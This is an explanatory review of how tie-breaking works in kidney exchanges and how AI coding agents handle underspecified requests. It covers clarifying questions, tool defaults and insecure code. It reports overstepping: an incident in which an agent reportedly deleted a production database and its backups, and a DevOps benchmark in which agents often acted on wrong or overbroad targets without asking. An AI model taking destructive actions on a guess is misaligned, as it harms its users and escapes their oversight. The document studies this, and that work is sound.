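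They gave each attribute two possible values, which makes eight patient profiles. Another 289 people then saw all 28 pairs of profiles and chose which patient in each pair should receive a single available kidney. From these 8,092 answers, they calculated a score for each profile with the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, a participant chooses a profile with score p over one with score q with probability p/(p + q).

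| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | none | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | none | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.011 |
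| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The matching program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then searches the plans with that many transplants for the one with the highest total score. Freedman and colleagues did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because survey respondents had not been asked whether, for example, one patient with a high score should come before two with lower scores.

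In simulations of five years of daily matching, both the original and the new program matched about 62% of pairs. The original program matched every profile at about that rate, while the new one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with a type O patient or a type AB donor. These are the hardest to match by blood type, because a type O patient can take only a type O kidney and only a type AB patient can take a type AB kidney. Other pairs were likely to be matched under either program.

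The size of the gaps between scores hardly mattered. When the researchers replaced the scores with numbers from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, the results were nearly the same, presumably because many ties are a choice between one patient and another, which depends only on whose score is higher.

The original program's even results across profiles are consistent with the uneven chances that Chang and colleagues found. A solver can pass over particular pairs because of their position in the network of possible transplants, regardless of how much the patient drinks. Averages by profile would not show this.

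Freedman and colleagues call the project a proof of concept and advise against using their scores in a real exchange. Their participants may not represent the public, and doctors, patients and donors had no say.

### When the same patients always lose

A follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), criticizes the fixed scores for hiding disagreement. The scores in the table imply that about 91% of participants would choose a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks over one who drinks heavily. But when a tie comes down to these two patients, the program chooses the one who rarely drinks every time.

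Freedman's alternative is to estimate how opinions vary across the population. Whenever a pair joins the exchange, the program draws a random set of priorities from this range of opinions and uses it to score the patients who could receive the kidney from that pair's donor. The priorities are ones that someone could plausibly hold, but they aren't the donor's own. Patients with profiles that the public favors still have an advantage, but a less reliable one.

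In 50 simulated runs, all versions again matched about 62% of patients. Freedman judged them by how highly the sampled priorities ranked the patients who received kidneys, from 1 for the best profile to 8 for the worst. The median was 3.24 with sampled priorities, 3.66 with fixed scores and 4.06 with equal weights. This is weak evidence that sampling serves the public better, because the new program optimized the same sampled priorities it was judged by. The argument that a tie-break should reflect minority views doesn't depend on this result.

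### Points, priorities and rarer ties

Real exchanges rarely just count transplants. The US national programme scores them with a points table, described in *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019) from OPTN, the national transplant network. Every possible transplant starts with 100 points. A patient who was under 18 at registration adds 100, a patient who once donated an organ adds 150, and a patient in the most highly sensitized category adds 2,000. Each day of waiting adds 0.07. The software selects the set of exchanges with the highest total, so a transplant for one very hard-to-match patient can outweigh several easier ones.

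These points would usually settle the three-pair example. If patients 1 and 3 differed only in that patient 1 had registered a day earlier, the plan with patient 1 would win by 0.07 points. As with citation paths, a score with decimals makes exact ties rare without making the top plan much better than the next. The points also fix some large trade-offs, such as a bonus for being under 18 that equals 1,429 days of waiting, or nearly four years.

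Chang and colleagues used the US points in their waiting-time simulation and still found a benefit from the lottery. But in that simulation, 200 pairs registered on the same day and so had identical waiting points. Pairs in a real programme register on different days, so there may be fewer ties for a lottery to decide.

Other countries apply several objectives in order. Spain's software first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the plans that reach that number, it looks for the most separate cycles and chains, then the most backup options in case a transplant cannot go ahead, and finally the highest total weight. According to NHSBT, the public body that runs the British scheme, the scheme considers the number of two-way exchanges first and the total number of transplants second. Its last step is a score based on earlier matching runs, sensitization, tissue match and the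 difference in age between donors.

Plans of equal size can differ in quality, and some of these extra objectives measure the difference. Six transplants can come from three swaps or from two three-way cycles. If each planned transplant has an independent 10% chance of falling through, and one failure stops its whole cycle, the swaps will produce about 4.9 transplants on average and the three-way cycles about 4.4. The number of planned transplants doesn't reflect this difference, and it would be a mistake to choose between the two plans by lottery.

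### Solver, lottery or second objective

The best argument for leaving ties to the solver is that it takes no extra work and nobody has to rank patients. But the solver can exclude the same pairs almost every time, which is more objectionable than choosing roughly at random. The only reason the exchange can give those patients is that the software returned another plan.

A lottery also avoids ranking patients, and it lets an exchange tell each of them what their chance was. *Fairness in Graph-Theoretical Optimization Problems* (2023) argues that exchanges should draw from a pool of plans because every patient left out of a single fixed plan will see it as unfair. The main objection is that a lottery ignores differences that many people think should count, such as whether a patient has waited four years or a week.

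A second objective can take account of such differences, and an exchange can publish it and invite criticism. Freedman and colleagues say the weights in real exchanges are often opaque and ad hoc, although OPTN invited public comment on its revised points before adopting them. The choice of second objective affects whether the same patients keep losing ties. Waiting points rise every day, so a patient who loses one tie is more likely to win the next, but a profile score doesn't change, so a 70-year-old who loses to a 30-year-old this month will lose to the next 30-year-old as well.

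The last two approaches can work together. Demeulemeester and colleagues assume that the exchange has already applied all its criteria, and use a lottery only to choose among the plans that still tie. Their methods can also include plans that score slightly below the best. An exchange with a points table would probably need this, since exact ties will be rare, and it would have to decide how large a difference in points to ignore. A tolerance of 7 points, for example, would let the lottery override a difference of 100 days in waiting time.

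## How coding models complete an ambiguous request

Nobody in a kidney exchange had a particular one of the tied plans in mind, but a person who asks for a program usually wants a particular behaviour, though the request may not make clear which one.

One exercise in MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks, is to write a function that returns the maximum value from a list mixing numbers and text. For the list [3, 7.5, "pear", 5], the function could return 7.5 (the largest number), 5 (the largest integer), or "pear" if it compares the items as text. Richter and Papadakis (2026) report in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the largest number on every trial, but the hidden tests required the largest integer.

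Earlier researchers had instead expected that if a request has several readings, a model that answers it repeatedly would produce several kinds of program. *ClarifyGPT* (2023) depends on this assumption. It has a model write several programs for the same request and asks the user a question if the programs behave differently.

### Ten programs that behave alike

Richter and Papadakis tested the assumption by sampling up to ten programs per task, at a setting that lets the model's output vary. They ran the programs on the same inputs and grouped those whose outputs always matched, even if the code differed. They stopped sampling when a second group appeared. If all ten programs fell into one group, the model had settled on a single reading of the request, which they call semantic collapse.

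Collapse is harmful if the model has settled on behaviour the user did not intend, and harmless otherwise. The programs look equally consistent either way, so only someone who knows the intended behaviour can tell which has happened.

Ten matching programs also don't prove that the model would never write a different one. If it writes a differently behaving program with probability ε, the chance that k samples all miss it is (1 − ε)^k. To keep that chance at or below δ, the number of samples has to be

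k = ⌈log δ / log(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this comes to 299 samples. Ten samples give the same confidence only about alternatives that the model would produce more than 26% of the time. For the 378 MBPP tasks, ten samples each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost about $13, and 300 would cost about $391.

Even 300 samples can reveal only the readings that the model's code sometimes follows. If the user wants the largest integer and the model never writes code that returns it, more sampling will not reveal the problem. The samples reflect the model's inductive bias and may cover only a small part of the solution set.

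### Agreement on the wrong reading

Richter and Papadakis tested three models on the original MBPP tasks and on versions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The table compares the original and ambiguous versions.

| Model | Original: first program correct | Ambiguous: first program correct | Ambiguous: at least one of ten correct | Ambiguous: all ten behave alike |
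|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.7% | 44.0% | 50.7% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.8% | 36.4% | 45.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5% | 39.0% | 51.2% | 73.0% |

Ambiguity cut the success rate roughly in half, and allowing ten attempts per task recovered only part of the loss. On at least half of the ambiguous tasks, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved alike.

Harmful collapse affected 10% to 16% of the original MBPP tasks, depending on the model, and 23% to 55% of the altered ones. For GPT-4.1-mini, the rate was 11% on the original tasks, 23% on the ambiguous ones, 32% on the incomplete ones and 50% on the contradictory ones. The contradictory tasks pose a different problem, because strictly speaking no program can satisfy them.

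Less complete descriptions had a smaller effect on two other benchmarks. On HumanEval, another set of short functions, harmful collapse started at about 3% and rose by a factor of up to 3.7. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, it started between 18% and 32% and barely changed. Contest problems are hard, so a model may interpret one correctly and still make the same mistake ten times. Both benchmarks also include sample inputs and outputs, which rule out some wrong readings.

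These rates may not carry over to ordinary programming. Most of the ambiguity is artificial, the programs are short Python functions, and newer models have replaced all three that Richter and Papadakis tested. The hidden tests also accept only one reading, although many programmers would defend returning the largest number.

A vaguer description can even help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) found that models did better on LiveCodeBench when problems were specified less fully, possibly because some of the original wording suggested the wrong concept. Richter and Papadakis tested their three models on the same altered problems and found a small decline, so the benefit may depend on the model.

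### Why disagreement is a poor warning

Disagreement among samples is some evidence that a task is underspecified. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, disagreement was on average nearly three times as high on the underspecified tasks as on the originals. But many of the underspecified tasks produced no disagreement, and a system that asks questions only when samples disagree will not ask about them.

Richter and Papadakis measured the consequences by simulating conversations in the style of *ClarifyGPT*. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several programs for each task. If the programs behaved differently, it also wrote a question for the user. A second language model, given the intended behaviour, answered as the user. This repeated until all the programs for the task behaved alike.

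The questions raised the success rate on the ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36.4% to 51.3%, which closed 38% of the gap to the original tasks. They closed 43% of the gap on the incomplete tasks and about 90% on HumanEval. But the share of ambiguous tasks with harmful collapse, where all the programs behaved in the same wrong way, also rose from 23.0% before any questions to 48.7% at the end. By then, the programs for every task agreed with one another.

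This happens because the questions come from differences between programs the model has already written. Suppose two programs return the largest number in a list but handle an empty list differently. The model's question will be about empty lists, and the user may never learn that both programs compare the wrong values.

Disagreement between programs can also cause false alarms, because two programs may differ only because one has a bug. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CONTRA* using *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a set of incomplete programming tasks that lists the questions each task needs. With GPT-5-mini, the *ClarifyGPT* method asked 37% of the needed questions, but only 14% of the questions it asked were needed.

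Fang and colleagues' own method starts with questions instead of programs. The model lists possible questions and discards any that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes two plausible answers and three programs for each answer, then runs all six programs on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two sets of programs reliably give different outputs. In the list example, the model would have to write programs for "only integers count" even if it would never have produced that reading unprompted.

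With GPT-5.5, this method asked 37% of the needed questions, and half of the questions it asked were needed. It missed the rest partly because it could ask at most five questions per task. When Fang and colleagues simply told GPT-5.5 to ask a question or write the code, 59% of its questions were needed, but it asked only 15% of the needed ones. GPT-5.5 is much newer than the models in the collapse experiments, but it still missed most of the gaps with either approach.

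### Deleting the wrong branch

A function that returns the wrong maximum does no harm until someone uses it. A coding agent can also run commands, so if it misreads a request, it may delete files or change a live service. In a 2026 incident, an agent that was reportedly working on a company's test environment deleted the production database and its backups.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe that case in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* and test how agents handle incomplete instructions in DevOps, the work of releasing and running software. They built 69 tasks from documented incidents, security flaws and the behaviour of real tools. Typical tasks include deleting an old branch of a code repository, rolling back a release and silencing an alert.

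Each task has one intended safe action, which stays the same while the instruction varies in three ways: four levels of clarity about what to do, four levels of clarity about which object to do it to, and two levels of potential damage. An unclear target might be "the old one" when several objects fit that description. The combinations make 32 instructions per task and 2,208 in all.

The agents worked in isolated containers, with no human approving their commands. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run. The table gives shares of all runs for the five combinations of agent software and model. In the remaining runs, the agent mostly refused, or stopped without acting or asking.

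| Agent software and model | Intended action only | Wrong target or too broad | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

Of the runs in which the agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% affected the wrong object or did more than the task required. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most safe successes and the most violations, because it acted in 83% of its runs and almost never asked.

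Vagueness about the target reduced safe successes the most. When the instruction identified the target uniquely, 67.9% of the runs in which agents acted were safe successes, compared with 8.6% at the vaguest level. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, lowering safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%. Potential damage hardly affected whether agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it could spread through a shared or production system.

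The 8.6% figure is a poor measure of the agents' skill, because even a perfect agent can only guess when several objects fit "the old one". The share of these runs in which agents acted anyway, 59.5%, is more informative. Agents asked more often as the target became less certain, presumably because it is easy to ask "which of these branches do you mean?" Greater danger doesn't prompt a question in the same way, since no particular fact is missing.

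The software around a model also affects how often it asks for clarification. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit way to ask, but they didn't test this.

The study used small or inexpensive models and switched off the approval step that many real deployments have, so its rates don't predict how often accidents happen in practice. The approval step may offer limited protection, though. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, which Anthropic links to fatigue from being asked so often.

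### What a question costs

Agents shouldn't ask about everything. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *LHAW* that questions interrupt the user, delay the work and, if they are too frequent, erode the user's trust. A sensible agent would weigh these drawbacks against the expected harm of a wrong guess.

Suppose an agent is 80% sure which branch the user wants to delete, and answering a question would take the user two minutes. If a wrongly deleted branch takes five minutes to restore, guessing wastes one minute on average, and the agent should go ahead. If the branch can't be restored and redoing the work would take eight hours, guessing wastes 96 minutes on average, and the agent should ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a fuller version of this comparison that also allows for the user correcting the agent after it acts.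 The DevOps agents seem to consider only how likely a mistake is, since they became somewhat more cautious when they were less sure of the target but not when a mistake would be worse.

Extra questions also help less and less. Pu and colleagues removed details from tasks that involve using software tools and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a simulated user to consult. When told that the user was a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions across 300 runs, which raised its average score by 16.7 percentage points. With no message about the user, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When told that the user was waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points, so the last 80 questions added only 2.3 points.

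But some models ask too few questions. On a set of software repair tasks with details removed, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, and the share of tasks it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs, and its share stayed at 79%.

Clarifying questions help more when an agent asks them early. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first tenth of a task, while clarifying which data or files to use remained useful until about halfway. Asking anything after the midpoint led to worse results than never asking, perhaps because the agent then had to undo work based on its first guess.

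When an agent should ask also depends on whether one person supervises several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, describe one agent that needs to know which time zone defines a business day in a sales report and another that needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both questions wait for the same person. In their mathematical model, an agent that has other work to do may do better to ask sooner, because the person can answer while it works. But a question the agent could have answered by searching old records may delay one that only the person can answer.

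### Whether the answer can be found elsewhere

Searching can replace asking only if the missing requirement is recorded somewhere. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, conclude that missing requirements have to come from the user. On incomplete MBPP tasks, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded 33.9% of the time, against 77.0% with the full descriptions. Two programs that automatically rewrite prompts to improve a model's results raised that 33.9% to 37.8% at best.

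A checklist of details that such tasks usually leave out helped far more. It included whether a function may change its input and whether order matters. When the model had the checklist in its instructions and could question a simulated user, its success rate rose by about 33 points over ten turns. The checklist helps the model identify what to ask, though it doesn't contain the user's answers.

That study gave the models only a prompt, whereas a coding agent usually has a whole project to examine. *RepoMAS* (2026) describes cases in which running the code or examining a repository's structure revealed requirements that the request had left out. Agents can therefore sometimes recover missing requirements, but these cases don't show how often, because the tasks included only requirements that could be found in the supplied material or by doing the work.

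The best evidence on larger projects comes from *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which built 100 tasks from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and a folder of project files, and it could question a simulated client without limit before writing the software. The table shows how two models did with different amounts of information.

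| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna: whole tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna: single requirements met | GLM-5.3 Flash: whole tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: single requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and files only | 6% | 37.5% | 5% | 36.0% |
| The same, plus questions to the client | 49% | 82.7% | 39% | 77.8% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 93.2% | 71% | 91.1% |

Without contacting the client, both models met more than a third of the individual requirements, which they either found in the request or the files or guessed correctly. Most of the missing information had to come from the client. Each task had about five requirements, and a model that meets each one a third of the time will rarely meet all five.

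Asking questions closed between half and two-thirds of the gap in whole tasks passed. Even GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed only 67% of the tasks after asking questions. The models decided when to stop asking, and by then the client had fully explained, on average, only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request. When the client had fully explained a requirement, the models later described it incorrectly only 3% to 6% of the time. They could probably gain more by asking about more requirements than by interpreting the answers better.

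The same two models did worse when Li and colleagues let them keep asking questions while writing the software. The share of tasks passed fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The researchers suggest that the models mixed up old assumptions with new answers.

Agents also ask about things they have already been told. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% concerned one the user had left out. Users omitted the most on tasks that involved finding information, but only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 asked questions in more than 5% of those cases.

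Users don't always have the right answer either. In one of these tasks, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data for 2024, and every attempt failed. The agent could have learned more by checking the website before it asked. Users may also have no preference on some points, such as which software library to use.

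## Which tools and safeguards coding agents supply when none is named

Someone who asks a coding agent to "add caching" wants an app to reuse recent results instead of computing them again, and may have no preference about which product does it. Unlike in the last section's requests, there is no unstated intention for the agent to misread, but it still has to install a product or write the code itself.

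In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, a study for the research company Amplifying, Ong and Vikati (2026) recorded which tools Anthropic's coding agent chose when prompts named no product. They wrote 100 prompts, such as "i need a database, what should i use", covering 20 kinds of tool. They gave these to Claude Code in four starter projects: a Next.js web app, a Python service, an app that runs in the browser, and a command-line tool. Not every prompt suited every project. Three models with three runs each produced 2,430 responses, of which 2,073 contained one identifiable main choice.

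In July 2026, Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* reported results from giving the same prompts to two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The table gives the most common choice for eight of the 20 kinds of tool.

| Need | Three earlier models | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests and releases automatically | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Taking payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
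| Ready-made interface parts | shadcn/ui, 90% | shadcn/ui, 52% |
| Hosting | Vercel, 77% | Vercel, 50% |
| Database | PostgreSQL, 58% | PostgreSQL, 53% |
| Caching | Redis, 42% | custom code, 57% |
| User login | custom code, 48% | custom code, 64% |
| Switching features on and off | custom code, 69% | custom code, 71% |

Across all 20 kinds of tool, the most common choice was to write custom code instead of using a product. This accounted for 11% of picks by the oldest model, Sonnet 4.5, rising to 20.5% for Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for Fable 5. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 wrote 16 and each time left a note naming Redis, a popular caching program, as the replacement if the app outgrew the cache.

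### Where a default comes from

The project has the largest effect on which tool Fable chooses. Fable's most common choice differed between projects for 13 of the 20 kinds of tool. Some of these differences are unavoidable, since a Python project needs a Python testing tool. Others depend on where the app will run. For sending email, Fable chose a service called Resend in 86% of its Next.js answers but wrote its own mail code in 60% of its Python answers. According to Amplifying, this is because the usual host for Next.js apps can't keep open the connection needed to send mail directly.

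Wording matters less. In the February study, an average of 76% of a question's phrasings led to the same top tool. A later comparison by Amplifying (2026) found that asking in Chinese instead of English also changed some choices. Part of this variation is chance. When Ong and Vikati ran the same prompt three times, all three runs agreed 73% of the time and two of the three agreed another 25%, so two runs of the same model would agree about 81% of the time.

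Amplifying compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 248 prompts to separate the effect of a model's generation from that of the individual model. The two agreed on whether to build or buy 95% of the time, but on the exact tool only 80% of the time. When asked for a service to switch features on and off, for example, Fable chose PostHog all nine times, while Opus 4.8 chose PostHog five times, LaunchDarkly three times and Statsig once. Amplifying concludes that willingness to build is a trait of the generation, while brand preference depends more on the individual model.

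The first conclusion has good support, because the two models build almost equally often and much more often than the three before them. The second has weaker support. If one model gives the same answer across runs only about 81% of the time, some of the 20% disagreement is probably chance. However, Amplifying compared each model's most common answers, which vary less than single runs.

Differences between model generations also have several possible causes, including the training data, the training methods and changes to the Claude Code software between February and June. In the Next.js project, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, a library for working with databases, in 79% of its answers, while Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle, a newer rival, in 100%. The February report attributes the change to more recent training data, but the July report gives both models the same training cutoff, August 2025, so newer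 data can't be the whole explanation. Each of these percentages comes from at most 15 responses.

A practical obstacle can also determine which tool an agent chooses. When Fable wrote its own login code for the browser app instead of using Supabase, a hosted service that includes login, it explained that "Supabase needs an account and API keys only you can create". A model's stated reason isn't always the real cause, but this one is plausible because an agent can finish custom code alone, unlike a sign-up.

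The companies' standing instructions to their agents seem to have little effect on which tools the agents choose. Ong, in *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack*, reports that the published copies name no frameworks. Claude Code's instructions tell it to follow the project's existing patterns, but a new project has few. A developer can name a tool with a line such as "Use Zustand for state" in a file the agent reads before each task. It is less clear how reliably such files work. Lulla and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*, found no controlled experiment on the question and registered a plan for one. They also point out that an agent may install a library without mentioning it in its reply, so the developer may not know there was a choice.

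### Claude Code and Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, often chooses differently from Claude Code. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave both agents 60 prompts in five projects, covering 12 mostly new kinds of tool. The agents had the same top choice for seven of the 12 kinds, and for six of those seven that choice was custom code.

Two of the clearest differences between the agents involved products their makers own. OpenAI had bought Statsig, which helps developers switch features on and off. Codex chose it in 20 of 75 responses, while Claude Code mentioned it in 21 of 75 but never chose it. Anthropic had bought Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Claude Code chose it in 19 of 30 responses and Codex in 4 of 30.

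Ong cautions that documentation, training data and default prompts could all produce this pattern without deliberate steering. Ong included these two kinds of tool because of the ownership link, and two products are too few to show a general tendency. A user who gets Bun by default can't tell from the result whether Anthropic's ownership influenced the choice.

### How far to trust these numbers

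Amplifying sells developer-tool companies measurements of how often agents choose their products, and advice on getting chosen more often. This gives it a reason to describe agents as powerful gatekeepers, but it has published the prompts and raw responses from the February study so others can check them.

In that study, a model extracted the main choice from each response, and a manual check of 50 extractions found about 85% correct. The share of custom code also depends on which questions are asked and how responses are counted. Opus 4.6 wrote custom code in 13.7% of its picks on the original prompts but in 33% in the Codex comparison, which counted a response as custom whenever the agent wrote the implementation itself. The build-or-buy trend is more reliable than any single percentage because Amplifying used the same prompts for all five models.

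The studies also can't separate the effect of a tool's popularity from that of its quality. Agents may choose GitHub Actions most often because it suits these projects best, or because it appears so often in the training data. Popularity alone doesn't explain every choice, since Claude Code never chose Redux, a well-established library for keeping track of an app's state, in 88 answers about state management in February.

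*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) found a stronger preference for familiar tools in older models. It tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In up to 45% of cases, the models used NumPy, a numerical library, when the reference solution didn't need it. Across 525 varied tasks, each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries. The main prompt told the models to use an external library, which ruled out writing solutions without one, but other wordings gave similar preferences.

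Twist and colleagues also asked models to write the initial code for projects that need high speed, such as a trading platform. The researchers considered Python a poor choice for these projects, but the models used it in 58% of cases and never used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors. The models' recommendations only weakly predicted what they used in code, so a user who asks which tool is best may get a different one when the model writes the program.

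### Working code that an attacker can exploit

Most users care whether their software is secure, but they may not mention security when they ask for something that works. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had each agent build a web app in six steps, with logins, file uploads and an administrator's area. The prompts described the features but left most security choices open. The researchers ran 12 sessions and attacked the finished apps with 33 tests.

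Claude Code always protected passwords with the bcrypt library, while Codex always used functions built into the programming language. Both methods are sound, so the choice hardly mattered. But none of the 12 apps limited how fast someone could guess passwords, and only three rejected a one-letter password. On the requirements the prompts did state, both agents passed at least 92% of the tests with FastAPI, a Python framework, and about 75% with Next.js. About half of that gap came from protections that FastAPI supplies automatically, so when an agent chooses a framework, it also gets that framework's defaults.

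Twelve sessions can show a habit, but they are too few to estimate its rate reliably. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the vulnerable code, described what it should do without mentioning security, and asked agents to write it again. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether an attack that succeeded against the old code also succeeded against the new code.

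Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. One task was to import archives of YAML files. Kimi K3's program passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it used the YAML library's default loader, which lets an uploaded file specify what kinds of object the program creates. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe loader. Both loaders meet the request, and a user testing with ordinary files would see no difference.

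Earlier benchmarks found similar rates. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote. In *SecureVibeBench* (2025), the best agent's code was both correct and secure on 23.8% of C and C++ tasks. However, these benchmarks use tasks on which human programmers had already made a security mistake, and Wu and colleagues favoured the hardest ones, so the vulnerability rates are probably much higher than in ordinary agent-written code.

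Asking for secure code helps. Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four models, adding one sentence that asked for code "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". Their pass rates imply the following shares of working code that failed the security tests.

| Model | Security not mentioned | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 47% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 75% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 76% | 56% |
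| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76% | 73% |

The reminder hardly changed how often the code worked. The secure programs were therefore already in the solution set, and the models could find many of them when asked.

The improvement depended on the kind of flaw. Even without the reminder, the models avoided about a third of memory errors, which a programmer can prevent with a check inside the code being written. They almost never stopped a program from revealing data it should withhold, and the reminder barely helped. Preventing such leaks requires knowing who may see which data. The specification didn't include that, so a request for "secure" code was still underspecified.

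Agents also take security defaults from the surrounding code. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects, each in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. In a second experiment, agents wrote new web applications, and placing unrelated insecure applications beside them lowered the share by only 3.4 points compared with placing none. Telling agents to be careful about security reduced the copying of insecure code but didn't stop it.

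When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. This result indicates that models often have the secure coding knowledge that Wu and colleagues suggest they still lack, but don't apply it while writing. If so, a separate review may catch flaws that a reminder doesn't prevent.

### One default, many users

A default that hardly matters to one user can matter when millions receive it. Suppose 1,000 companies each need a library, and ten equally good ones exist, each with a 1% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If the companies are spread evenly over the ten, a flaw in one library affects 100 of them, but if an agent gives them all the same library, a flaw in it affects all 1,000. Each company's risk is 1% either way, so none has a reason of its own to choose differently. The average number affected is also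 the same, 10 a year, but with the shared default one flaw can hit every company at once.

A library's popularity also both raises and lowers the real risk to each company, because a widely used library is a more valuable target but more people examine it. Ong and Vikati describe an attack in March 2026 on Axios, a JavaScript library with about 83 million downloads a week. The attacker took over the lead maintainer's account and published two versions containing malicious software. A security firm flagged them within six minutes.

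Agents also sometimes request an old release of a library, presumably because it is the one they saw in training, and many users may then receive the same known flaws. *YUL* (2026) describes a program that checks the official package list and blocks such requests. In runs where agents had requested old versions, the program moved them to the latest version in 39 of 42 cases with Claude Opus and 52 of 54 with a DeepSeek model.

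The clearest evidence that defaults spread comes from a trivial choice, the random seed. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Programmers have long liked the seed 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 to 91.9% in May 2026. Variable names and routine code also became more alike, but the contestants' overall approaches stayed as varied as before. Burtch argues that people specify the method they want and leave the rest to the model, so only the parts they leave open converge. However, contests reward originality, and people with less reason to stand out may leave the method open too.

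*Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent rise in code similarity in 50 long-lived open-source projects, and code quality was largely stable. But the study compared code within each project, which can't show whether different projects are becoming more alike. Established projects had also chosen most of their main tools before agents arrived, so the effect of agents' defaults should be strongest in new projects.

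A coding agent's default can decide which toolmakers get new users. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) proposes a cycle in which popular tools appear more often in the training data, models handle them better, and more people adopt them. *Rethinking Technology Stack Selection with AI Coding Proficiency* (2025) supports one step, finding that the same model can write much better code with one library than with a similar competitor. If the default is the library the model handles better, a user who rejects it gets worse code, which makes the default look right. Nobody has measured the whole cycle, and the shift from Prisma to Drizzle shows that an established tool can lose its place from one model to the next.

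Custom code avoids reliance on a shared library, but the same model may still write many of the programs. For 56% of the tasks in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, none of the six models produced code that was both working and secure. If the models failed independently, the figure would be about 24%. Part of the overlap arises because some tasks are harder for every model, but using a different model would often not have helped. Flaws in custom code may also be harder to repair. A library's maintainers can publish one corrected version for everybody, whereas a flaw that a model has written into thousands of separate programs has to be found and fixed in each one.

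## When the difference between equally good solutions matters

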